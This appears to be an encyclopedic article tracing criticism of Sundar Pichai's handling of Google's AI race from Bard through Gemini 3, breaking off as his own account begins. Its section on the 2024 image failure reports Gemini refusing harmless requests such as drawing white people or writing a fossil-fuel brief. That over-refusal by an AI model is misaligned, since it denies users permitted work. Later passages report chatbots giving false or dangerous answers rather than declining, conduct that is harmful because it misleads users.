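# Criticism of Sundar Pichai's leadership in the AI race, and his replies

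## The Bard launch and the "peacetime CEO" label, 2022–2023

Sundar Pichai joined Google in 2004, ran its Chrome browser and Android phone software, and became its chief executive in October 2015. He is also chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, commentators and some Google employees have argued that he is too cautious or too slow to lead the company in the AI race. Others have complained that Google under Pichai rushed out its AI products and neglected safety. The criticism first became loud in 2023 over Bard, Google's first public chatbot. It returned in 2024 after a failure of Google's image generator. ITPro's *Sundar Pichai could be on the ropes at Google* reported that the failure led the analyst Ben Thompson to suggest changes that might include Pichai himself. The criticism returned again in 2026, after a year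 of recovery.

Pichai owes his position to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998 and put him in charge of Alphabet too in December 2019. In *A letter from Larry and Sergey*, they wrote that it was time to "assume the role of proud parents". They stayed on the board, kept their voting power, and promised to keep talking to Pichai regularly.

Critics cannot vote out Alphabet's board, and through it Pichai, unless at least one founder joins them. Shareholders elect the directors every year by majority, and the directors choose the chief executive. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten and a Class C share carries none. The founders hold nearly all of Class B, which makes up about an eighth of the voting shares but has about 59% of the votes. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page with 27.4% of the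 total vote and Brin with 25.3% as of 6 April 2026, which leaves 47.3% for everyone else. Elliot Lutzker, a lawyer who examined Alphabet's charter for Fortune (2019), found that Class B shares lose their extra votes when the holder dies or gives up control of the entity that owns them.

### Horowitz's distinction

The "peacetime CEO" label that Pichai's critics used in 2023 predates his time as CEO. In *Peacetime CEO/Wartime CEO*, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz (2011) defined peacetime as when a company has a large advantage in a growing core market, and wartime as when it is fending off an imminent threat to its existence. His peacetime example was Google's effort to speed up the internet. Google dominated search so thoroughly that faster browsing brought it more searches. His wartime example was Intel in the mid-1980s, when Andy Grove took the company out of memory chips, a business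 that employed 80% of its staff, because Japanese competitors could have bankrupted it.

In Horowitz's account, a peacetime chief executive seeks broad agreement, leaves detailed decisions to others and tolerates departures from the plan. A wartime one has a single target, permits no disagreement about it and "violates protocol in order to win". Horowitz considered each style effective in the right situation and thought one person could learn both, with difficulty.

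Horowitz wrote the essay in response to Eric Schmidt handing the job of Google chief executive back to Page. He saw the change as a peacetime leader giving way to a founder who meant to fight, especially in social networking, where Google was behind. But he called Google the most characteristically peacetime business in the industry and wrote that Page's success might depend on whether its culture could change. This was four years before Pichai became chief executive, so it is hard to attribute Google's habit of consensus to his temperament alone.

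Calling Pichai a peacetime chief executive implies that Google faces a threat to its survival and that his manner does not suit that threat. Horowitz based his essay on his own career and a handful of famous cases, and it includes no measure an outsider could use to tell when a company has entered wartime.

### Complaints before ChatGPT

Executives were calling Pichai slow well over a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Some Google Executives Wish Sundar Pichai Would Make Decisions Faster* (Wakabayashi, 2021), a New York Times report from June 2021, drew on interviews with fifteen current and former executives, who spoke anonymously for fear of angering Google and Pichai. They described a paralysing bureaucracy and "a bias toward inaction", and said that Pichai dwelt on business and personnel decisions and delayed them. Noam Bardin, who joined Google with the mapping service Waze in 2013, criticised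 the company under his own name after he left in February 2021. In a blog post quoted in EMTV's copy of the report, he wrote that the innovation problems "will only get worse as the risk tolerance will go down".

The complaint was by then at least three years old. *Alphabet's reserved boss is causing a stir* (Abril, 2021), published in Fortune, reported that several vice presidents had emailed Pichai around 2018 about delays in getting answers from him and had asked for more decisive leadership. Fifteen executives are a small sample of a large company, and people who have quit have reasons to be harsh. But these complaints came too early to be hindsight about chatbots.

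Pichai's defenders mostly pointed to results. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the brokerage AB Bernstein, told Abril that Pichai had done a "phenomenal job" for investors and that slow decisions are what one should want from someone steering a big ship. Alphabet's market value had risen from about $900 billion to $1.67 trillion in the eighteen months since Pichai took over. Former colleagues interviewed by Fortune (2019) when he was promoted had praised his technical depth. One of them, Goel, described him going straight to the whiteboard to work on a problem. In Horowitz's terms, this is praise for a good peacetime chief executive, and it dates from a period that looked like peacetime.

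Critics in 2021 used "risk averse" in more than one sense. One of them, David Baker, a former director of engineering, told the Times that Google had become more risk averse as it became more financially secure. Baker had resigned over the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's Ethical AI team, who left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. He is therefore unlikely to have wanted Google to pay less attention to the dangers of its technology. His complaint fits better with the executives' remark about a "fixation on public perception", since a company can guard its reputation closely and still treat its internal critics badly.

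### The launch

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021 but did not open it to the general public. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year and founded the start-up Character.AI, after executives had turned down their requests to release a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. According to CNBC, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google's systems were comparable, but that wrong answers would hurt its reputation more than a small start-up's because people trust what Google tells them.

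On 21 December 2022, the New York Times reported a "code red" at Google, an internal alarm that moves staff onto an urgent threat, and said Pichai had reassigned teams to build AI products. In January the paper reported that he had brought Page and Brin into meetings on AI strategy. Pichai said in March that he had not issued a code red himself. Years later, he confirmed that Google had been under pressure and credited OpenAI with launching first, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

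Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, showed a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Google's publicity included an animation in which a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, the day of a Google event in Paris that failed to impress investors. Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower, which took about $100 billion off the company's value.

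That number became the standard evidence against Pichai, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors were reacting to Microsoft's and Google's events as well as to one wrong sentence about a telescope. Microsoft's demonstration also had errors, including garbled figures from a clothing company's accounts, which the search researcher Dmitri Brereton pointed out a week later, but Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall. Alphabet's loss did not last. Its shares returned about 59% over 2023, according to its proxy statement, better than roughly 87% of the hundred large American companies with which its board compares it. The fall does show how nervous investors had become about Google's place in search.

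Employees were angry too, but they wanted more of the patience that other critics held against Pichai. On an internal message board where staff post jokes and captioned pictures, CNBC found popular posts calling the Bard launch "rushed, botched" and myopic. The employees who wrote them linked the launch to the 12,000 job cuts Pichai had announced in January, and one asked him to return to a long-term outlook.

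Most of those other critics were outside Google. On the day of the fall, the technology writer and investor Om Malik (2023) called the demonstration a symptom of "a bigger disease" at a company that had been slow to act on AI. He called Pichai "a risk averse leader" and said investors at any other company would demand the chief executive's removal, but Google's founders had anointed him. Forbes applied the word "peacetime" to Pichai the same year. In a feature for the magazine on how Google had fallen behind in a field it helped create, Nieva, Konrad and Cai went back to 2016, when Pichai declared that Google would be an "AI-first" company. They attributed the lost lead to past scandals, botched launches and a talent drain. Their explanation is less personal than Malik's, since even a bolder chief executive would have inherited some of the wariness caused by the scandals and some of the loss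 of engineers. Still, Pichai had been in charge throughout that period and had set the AI-first goal himself.

Critics also complained about a lack of clarity. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that employees asked Pichai about Bard's purpose at a staff meeting in early March, and the product's head told them it was a collaborative AI service and "not search". A month later, Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, was still asking for a plain explanation of what AI would do to Google's search engine, the company's main source of income.

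### The staff who wanted Bard stopped

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and called it an experiment. In April Bloomberg reported on the preceding weeks, based on internal documents and interviews with eighteen current and former employees. Workers who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a message pleading with Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it.

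The most serious charge concerned the review of Bard's risks. According to Bloomberg, members of Google's responsible-innovation team judged in a risk evaluation submitted in March that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Jen Gennai, the head of the team, overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis up to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental release with safeguards. The New York Times had reported the same month that two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch. Nobody disputes that reviewers objected and Google went ahead, but people disagree about whether senior leaders weighed the objection properly or pushed it aside because a competitor was ahead.

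In late March, researchers and executives published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful AI systems for six months. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that Pichai would not commit Google to the pause. In May, Google executives announced AI features across the company's products at its developer conference. The Daily Beast's *Google Wants to Play Both Sides of the AI Arms Race* then contrasted Pichai's talk of responsibility with the company's actions.

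### Too slow and too hasty

Critics called Pichai too cautious and, within a few months, not cautious enough, but the two complaints concern different decisions. The first is about when Google chose to enter the market. Google had first shown LaMDA eighteen months earlier, yet the public still could not talk to it freely when ChatGPT appeared. The second is about Google's haste after it decided to enter. Less than seven weeks passed between the report of a code red and the announcement of Bard, and the public could use Bard six weeks after that. The delay helps explain the haste. If Google had given outsiders a limited chatbot in 2021 or early 2022, its reviewers could have studied real mistakes without pressure from a competitor's launch.

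In Horowitz's list, a wartime chief executive breaks protocol to win, and a risk review before a launch is a form of protocol. People who wanted Pichai to act like a wartime leader in early 2023 were therefore asking, knowingly or not, for some of the conduct that Bloomberg's sources objected to.

The critics do disagree about whether Google should have released Bard in March 2023. Malik's argument implies that it should have come out sooner, while the reviewers wanted Google to hold it back. The answer depends on how much harm a chatbot does when it is often wrong but carries a warning about its errors, and in the spring of 2023 nobody had much evidence on that.

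### Pichai's replies

Pichai replied in a series of interviews, and began by conceding the fault. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April, Scott Pelley asked him whether Bard was producing many hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. Pichai said yes, and added that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem". He said it was a matter of intense debate whether anyone could, but he expected progress. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, saw this as a worried company's attempt to take the high road, and noted that Google had given Bard a button for checking its answers by ordinary search. Pichai's point is a sound reply to criticism of the telescope error, since ChatGPT and Bing made things up too. It is a weaker reply to the reviewers, because a flaw that every developer shares can be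 a reason for all of them to wait.

Two weeks earlier he had spoken to Newton and Roose (2023) in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, an episode of their podcast *Hard Fork*. The hosts told listeners that Google could either scramble to catch up or move slowly with a technology that might do harm, and the dispute has run along much the same lines ever since. Pichai declined to choose, saying Google would be bold in releasing products and responsible in how it did so. His one concrete example was that Google had launched Bard on a small version of LaMDA although it had more capable models. He compared the result to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars, and said a stronger model would follow soon. The weakness that reviewers mocked was therefore partly deliberate. However, a smaller model is also cheaper to run, and using one did not make Bard's advice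 on scuba diving any safer.

Pichai answered the charge of lateness by arguing that getting a product right matters more than being first. He had already made this argument to staff in a February memo, reminding them that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market. He also stressed responsible progress and asked them to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, according to Torres (2023), in *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo*. In September 2023, he predicted to Wired that the order of the launches would not matter in five to ten years.

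Pichai gave the fullest version of this argument in a June interview with Bloomberg, which Pastis (2023) reported for Fortune in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*. People ask Google what dose of Tylenol to give a three-year-old, he said, and "there's no room to get that wrong". This improves on the December 2022 argument about Google's reputation because it focuses on the risk to the child. It also explains why Google insisted that Bard was "not search". The company kept its chatbot on a separate site, marked as an experiment, where mistakes would do less harm, and changed the search engine more slowly. The argument's weakness is that users do not choose between a chatbot and a search engine according to how much a mistake would matter. Someone who asks a chatbot about diving needs a correct answer as much as the parent does, and Google's own testers had seen Bard fail on that kind of question.

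In the same interview, Pichai said he felt Google was better placed for AI than it had been for the shift to mobile phones, a market it entered after Apple and went on to dominate with Android. Pastis pointed out that Schmidt had been chief executive then, with the support of both founders, and thought Pichai's tone was unlikely "to get anyone to scramble the jets". Pichai usually spoke in a normal tone, which Horowitz's wartime leader rarely does. Bloomberg also asked about Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said in February that he wanted people to know he had made Google dance. Pichai replied that Nadella had said it so that interviewers would ask about it.

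On 20 April 2023, the day after Bloomberg's article on the overruled reviewers, Pichai announced that Google would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had developed inside the company in California, while DeepMind was a London firm that Google had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the combined Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. The laboratories had long competed for computing power and had built large language models separately. The merger ended this kind of arrangement, which Horowitz associated with peacetime, when a company can pursue many projects at once. AllMind AI's *Did Google co-founder Sergey Brin's return save Google in the AI race?*, a summary of Pichai's later account, lists the merger as one factor in Google's later output, along with a company-wide shift from caution to faster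 work that coincided with Brin's return to hands-on engineering. The new laboratory's first large task was to build a single family of models to replace the ones behind Bard, which Google released as Gemini that December.

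## Gemini's image failure and the calls for a new chief executive, 2024

Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024, about a week after adding an image generator. Within a fortnight users were sharing pictures with serious historical errors. When they asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini drew some as Black men and Asian women. Gizmodo (2024) also reported pictures of Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Complaints about Bard had mostly concerned Google's timing, but critics now asked what kind of company would release such a product, and some concluded that it needed a new chief executive.

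### Two faults in the tuning

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search and advertising, gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He blamed two faults in the tuning, the stage at which developers adjust how a trained model behaves. Because its users live all over the world, Google had tuned the feature to show people of several ethnicities when asked for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning did not make an exception for requests where a range of people was plainly wrong, such as a white veterinarian with a dog or people from a particular historical setting. The second fault was that the model became more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it misread as sensitive.

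Those two faults account for both kinds of complaint, the invented soldiers and the refusals. Raghavan did not explain how the feature had passed Google's checks. The statistician Nate Silver argued the same day that a request for Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", so anyone who tried the feature should have seen the problem. SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that Google had approved images of people after several internal reviews, but had not tested all the ways the feature might behave unexpectedly. No company could test all of them, but Google could have tested requests for Vikings. In early March, Sergey Brin conceded to a gathering of programmers that Google had "messed up", and he blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing.

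Alphabet's shares held steady on the Thursday of the pause and on the Friday, then fell about 4.5% on Monday 26 February. One estimate put the loss in market value that day at about $90 billion, which looks a little high, since 4.5% of a company then worth about $1.8 trillion is roughly $80 billion. The drop was smaller than the one after Bard's telescope error. By that Monday, people were also sharing Gemini's written answers, which did more than the pictures to turn a product fault into an argument about Pichai.

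### From a product fault to the chief executive

On the day of the fall, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published the fullest case for removing Pichai. The week before, he had blamed the pictures on timidity, arguing that Google feared accusations of bias so much that it was willing to distort history. Gemini's written answers changed his mind. It would not help to promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and it would not say whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Thompson reasoned that a company that was merely frightened would not let its product express such views, which he attributed to the politics of a faction among Google's staff.

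Thompson then cited Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, who argued that a successful company's assumptions become so fixed that its own people can no longer see or question them. Thompson's example was Microsoft, whose employees staged a mock funeral for the iPhone when their own phone software was already doomed. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, kept assuming that Windows belonged at the centre of everything, and Microsoft recovered after Satya Nadella dropped that assumption. Thompson thought Google's dominance of search had allowed a similar delusion to persist, that the company had the right and even the duty to tell users what to believe. He held its leaders responsible because Schein had also argued that creating and managing culture may be the only thing of real importance that leaders do. Thompson wrote that Google had to get rid of the employees who used it for a political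 programme and those who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

Thompson conceded that Google's revenue and profits were as high as ever, and he called Gemini 1.5, a model Google had announced that month, an incredible breakthrough. He thought Google should dominate AI, which made its failure harder to excuse.

Gemini's answers are doubtful evidence of its developers' intentions, because a model tuned too hard against one kind of bias can produce absurd results that none of its developers believe. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, took this view. As he understood it, nobody at Google had set out to make the Pope a woman, and the fault lay in the safeguards on top of the model. He saw the episode as a sign of how fast Google was now moving. Kantrowitz (2024), in *Inside the Crisis at Google*, wrote that stories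 of a culture war credited Google with more organisational coherence than it had. Pichai was responsible for the company's pace and its structure, so neither haste nor poor coordination would clear him, though neither would justify a purge of employees with political opinions.

Other critics asked for less than Thompson did. Silver wanted Google to shut Gemini down until it was ready. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein, who had defended Pichai's slow decisions in 2021, asked whether the current management was the right team to guide Google through its next period, but he did not call for anyone to leave.

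Shmulik's question rests on the fact that Google had bungled two prominent AI launches in about a year under the same leaders, and on the possibility that people who ran a dominant business well are less suited to a contest. It does not depend on any theory about the beliefs of Google's staff. One faulty feature, three weeks old, is a reasonable basis for asking whether the leadership fits the job but thin evidence for replacing a chief executive, and Thompson had to add a diagnosis of the whole company to argue for that.

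### Search income and the Gartner forecast

Pichai's defenders pointed out that Alphabet's value had risen under him from about $400 billion in 2015 to about $1.7 trillion, and that search still earned well. That is a strong record, but Microsoft, Thompson's example of a company renewed by a new chief executive, grew from a similar value to about $3 trillion over the same years. Eight years of growth also do not show how Google would cope with chatbots, which had been a serious competitor for only fifteen months.

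Three days before Google paused the image feature, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents instead. Critics who expected chatbots to reduce the use of search engines relied on this forecast. The press release gave no baseline or method.

Search Engine Journal published a list of objections to the forecast. One was that a chatbot's answer then cost about ten times as much to produce as an ordinary search result, which seemed to rule out AI as a replacement for search. That objection is much weaker now. Google puts AI answers into search on a huge scale, and Alphabet reported in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3. Another objection, that Gartner had assumed search engines would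 stay as they were, has held up much better.

In October 2026 Pichai announced that Google's search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, and credited the company's investment in AI. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives search revenue for the quarter as $63.35 billion, up 12%. The growth in searches does not necessarily prove Gartner wrong, because Gartner and Pichai were measuring different things.

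Gartner's phrase covers traditional searches on every search engine, while Pichai was counting all queries on Google, including those in AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search. *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) reported that Google is merging AI Mode, classic search and AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear above the links, into a single service. A question someone would have asked a chatbot in 2024 may therefore count as a Google query today. A person who asks an AI three follow-up questions may also add to the count without having more to find out. *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) pointed out that Pichai gave no growth figure or breakdown by product.

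How close Gartner came depends on what counts as "traditional" search. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in data from the analytics firm Similarweb for October 2026. If "traditional" means everything outside AI Mode, Google's traditional volume could have fallen by a quarter only if its total had shrunk by about a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with Pichai's statement. A stricter definition would also exclude searches that bring up an AI Overview, which appears on about a fifth of results pages, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Excluding both kinds leaves roughly three quarters of today's searches, so Gartner could have come close. But most of the change would then have happened inside Google, whereas the critics had expected Google's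 rivals to take the searches.

The shift in habits that Gartner described did occur among people who took up chatbots. In a working paper summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht followed 2,041 Americans who began using a chatbot regularly in the technology's first year. Their searching did not change for about five months, then declined until they made 21.7% fewer searches on traditional engines than before. They asked search engines fewer questions but still typed in the names of websites they wanted to reach. The data cover desktop computers in 2022 and 2023, before Google put AI answers at the top of its results.

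Figures for searches per person in 2026 are less settled. Tubefilter (2026) reported in February that searches per American Google user had fallen 20% in a year, while the European figure was fairly flat. PPC Land then reported a rebound in the United States, from 95.3 searches per user in December to 102.5 in March. Total searches can rise while searches per user fall if more people use Google, or if they search in ways that such panels miss.

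The forecast was wrong that Google would lose its searchers, but the worry about income holds up better. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, quoted Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, saying that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search and that its growth had held revenue back. Forrester has a stake in the subject, as the head of a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but the admission came from Schindler.

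### The memo of 27 February

Pichai wrote to staff on the Tuesday evening after the shares fell, and Albergotti published the memo in full. Pichai said some of Gemini's text and image responses had offended users and shown bias. He called this "completely unacceptable" and wrote that "we got it wrong". Fortune (2024) took the memo as an admission that Gemini had openly favoured ethnic minorities, though Pichai did not specify whom the bias had favoured. He reported substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts and promised a review of what had happened, structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, stronger evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

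This was a direct answer to Silver. Pichai accepted that the fault lay partly in how Google decides a product is ready, a subject Raghavan had barely discussed. But he did not name anyone who had approved the feature or give a date by which the new checks would apply.

Pichai barely addressed Thompson's charge that Google's culture had gone wrong. He called the company's mission of organising the world's information "sacrosanct" and wrote that its products had always aimed to be unbiased, which in effect denied the charge without arguing against it. That reply could satisfy anyone who thought the fault was technical. Hassabis had hoped on 26 February to have the feature back within a few weeks, but Google restored images of people only at the end of August, with a newer image model and at first for paying subscribers.

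### AI Overviews

On 14 May 2024, eleven weeks after the memo that promised launch checks, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within days, users were sharing summaries that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

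The February mistakes came from Gemini's image tool applying its tuning too broadly, whereas these came from AI Overviews presenting jokes from the web as fact. Liz Reid, the head of search, explained at the end of May that some of the questions were so odd that the web had little serious material on them. Google then restricted the use of satire and forum posts and made more than a dozen other changes. Reid said Google had tested the feature extensively but could not have reproduced millions of people making new searches. That is a fair defence for a question about eating rocks, which few people had ever asked, but it would not have excused the Viking images.

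Pichai discussed the problem with The Verge in an interview published on 20 May, before the worst examples had spread. He again called hallucination unsolved, and added that it was in some ways inherent to language models. He said Google was making progress on accuracy, and that a feature could be very useful even if it was sometimes wrong. In 2023 he had wanted to keep such errors out of search. In February 2024, Raghavan had advised people to rely on Google Search where Gemini might be unreliable, but AI Overviews put a language model's answers at the top of the search page. Pichai had accepted a risk that he had earlier given as a reason for going slowly, which left critics who had called him too cautious with little ground to object.

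### The reorganisations of April and October

On 18 April, in the first of the year's structural changes, Pichai brought the teams that build AI models together in Google DeepMind. He moved responsible-AI researchers there so that they would work closer to the models, while other safety staff joined a central team that was to do more testing. He also combined the Android and Chrome teams with the one that makes Google's phones and other devices. Of everything he did in 2024, the changes to testing came closest to what he had promised in February.

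In the same announcement, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The immediate cause was sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, over which Google had just dismissed 28 people. The statement came closer than anything in the February memo to Thompson's demand that Google remove the people who brought politics into its products, but it was about conduct at work and did not settle how a chatbot should answer political questions.

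The second reorganisation, in October, affected Gemini more directly. The team behind the Gemini app moved from Raghavan's division into Google DeepMind, which put the people who built the product and those who built its models under Hassabis. This was a remedy for the lack of coherence Kantrowitz had blamed. Raghavan gave up search and advertising to become Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox succeeded him. In Google's *The AI opportunity*, Pichai thanked Raghavan for the strong foundation and the group of leaders he had built. He did not connect the change with the failure in February, and calling it a punishment would be a guess.

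Alphabet's board, which the founders controlled, had to decide Shmulik's question; Pichai could not settle it by moving other executives. The board kept him as chief executive.

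## The December 2024 message to staff and the recovery of 2025

Pichai kept his job, but he still faced the question of why Google, with its money and researchers, was not clearly ahead. Nadella had said that Google should have been the "default winner" in AI, and an interviewer put the remark to Pichai at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024. PPC Land's *Google deepens AI focus while facing antitrust scrutiny* reports that Pichai offered to compare Google's models with Microsoft's own at any time, and added, "They're using someone else's models." The criticism of Microsoft was fair, since it relied on OpenAI, but it did not answer critics who were comparing Google with OpenAI itself. McKay's *Google CEO Projects AI Slowdown in 2025, Challenges Microsoft to Model Showdown* (2024) reports that Pichai also rejected the suggestion that Google had lost its lead.

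### The strategy meeting

Pichai sounded less sure of Google's position two weeks later, when he spoke to employees on 18 December about the coming year. CNBC obtained audio of the meeting, and Ma (2024) summarised its account in *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'*. Pichai said that 2025 would be "critical", that "the stakes are high" and that Google had to move faster. He told staff more than once to stay scrappy. Techzine's *Google CEO Pichai warns* adds that he cited Page and Brin as examples of how tight limits can lead to inventive solutions, and said that hiring does not solve every problem. Alphabet then had about 5% fewer employees than at the end of 2022.

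He also acknowledged the pressure from regulators. In August a federal judge had ruled that Google illegally held a monopoly in search, and in November the Justice Department had asked the court to make Google sell Chrome. The department was also suing Google over its advertising technology. Pichai attributed the scrutiny to Google's size and success, and asked employees not to let it distract them.

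The biggest task for 2025 was to win more consumers for the Gemini app. Pichai expected it to be the next Google product to reach 500 million users, and said there was work to do "to close the gap and establish a leadership position". One employee asked what Google would do about ChatGPT becoming as synonymous with AI as Google is with search. Pichai passed the question to Hassabis, who promised the app a "turbo charge" and said that Google's products would "evolve massively" over the next year or two. Hassabis also said that Google had no plans for a subscription as expensive as OpenAI's $200 a month, though the company introduced one at $250 a month five months later.

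Pichai judged Google's models and its app separately, so he could deny at DealBook that Google was behind and still talk of a gap at the meeting. Wallstreetcn's *Google held a strategic meeting for 2025* (2024) describes a chart he showed staff that put Gemini 1.5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT models. A company's own chart is weak evidence that its models are better, but this one does show that he thought Google had good models and too few people using them. He also repeated his 2023 argument that Google did not need to be first if its product was the best. This time, though, he had a number by which employees, and later everyone else, could judge him.

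### Users, rankings and a court ruling

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It immediately ranked first on LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, with a lead of about 40 points. The Gemini app was still well behind its rivals. It had 350 million monthly users in March, against 600 million for ChatGPT and 500 million for Meta's assistant, according to figures from court testimony that an interviewer put to Pichai in May.

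Gemini had 450 million monthly users by July and 650 million by October, passing Pichai's target within ten months of the meeting. The fastest growth came after Google released an image model called Nano Banana in August, which people used to edit photographs and make memes. Eighteen months before that release, Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The timing suggests that Nano Banana brought in many of the new users, although Google was adding other features over the same months.

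The app did not close the gap with ChatGPT. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users, while Google counts monthly users, so the real gap is larger than the difference between the two totals. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cited estimates of website visits, which avoid this problem. In November Gemini's site had 1.35 billion visits, up 14% in a month. That was about a quarter of ChatGPT's 5.84 billion, which was slightly down.

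On 2 September, Judge Amit Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome. He barred the company from exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and required it to share some search data with competitors, but he let it go on paying companies such as Apple to feature its products. Alphabet's shares rose about 9% the next day. Mehta based his decision partly on the real competition that AI chatbots now posed to search, so the rise of ChatGPT, which critics had held against Pichai for almost three years, helped Google keep its browser.

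Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. Reuters later wrote that Gemini "briefly overtook competitors" that month, in an article The Business Times ran as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), and the main public rankings support this. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Pro three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and first on five of the ten. Google had never led that index before. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* (2025) reported that the model also came first in every major category on LMArena, including text, vision and web development.

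Gemini 3 Pro did not lead on every measure. Artificial Analysis (2025) found it ahead on only two of three coding tests. On a test of factual knowledge, it gave more correct answers than any other model, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, a higher hallucination rate than other models had. Running the whole index on Gemini 3 Pro also cost $1,201, more than for any model except Grok 4, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

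OpenAI's response is better evidence of Google's recovery than any one score, because a competitor has no reason to flatter Gemini. On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red in a memo to employees. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, reported that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans and other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Altman had already warned staff of "rough vibes" caused by Google's resurgence. But OpenAI had raised such alarms before, over the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so they do not always mean that it has lost its lead. On 11 December it released GPT-5.2 and returned to the top of many closely watched benchmarks, where Google had led for little more than three weeks.

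Investors valued Alphabet at about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2024 and about $3.8 trillion a year later. Some of that increase came from Mehta's ruling and some from general enthusiasm for AI companies, but by then few people were arguing that chatbots would ruin Google.

A few critics still wanted Pichai gone. On the day Gemini 3 launched, the BBC published an interview in which he said there were "elements of irrationality" in AI investment, that no company would be immune if a bubble burst, and that people should not blindly trust what AI tells them. *The Pichai panic*, a column in The Express Tribune, called the interview sabotage, blamed it for a fall in technology shares and said Pichai was never cut out for the AI age. The column treats Google's $90 billion of annual spending as an overspend, but Pichai had given that figure as the total. It also offers no evidence that the interview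 moved the market. Its more interesting claim is that Hassabis had rescued Google and Pichai had merely got out of the way.

### Pichai's account

Pichai gave his own account in interviews between May and November 2025. The hosts were not hostile. David Friedberg of the *All-In* podcast had joined Google on the same day as Pichai, and Logan Kilpatrick, who interviewed him for Google's podcast, works at Google DeepMind.

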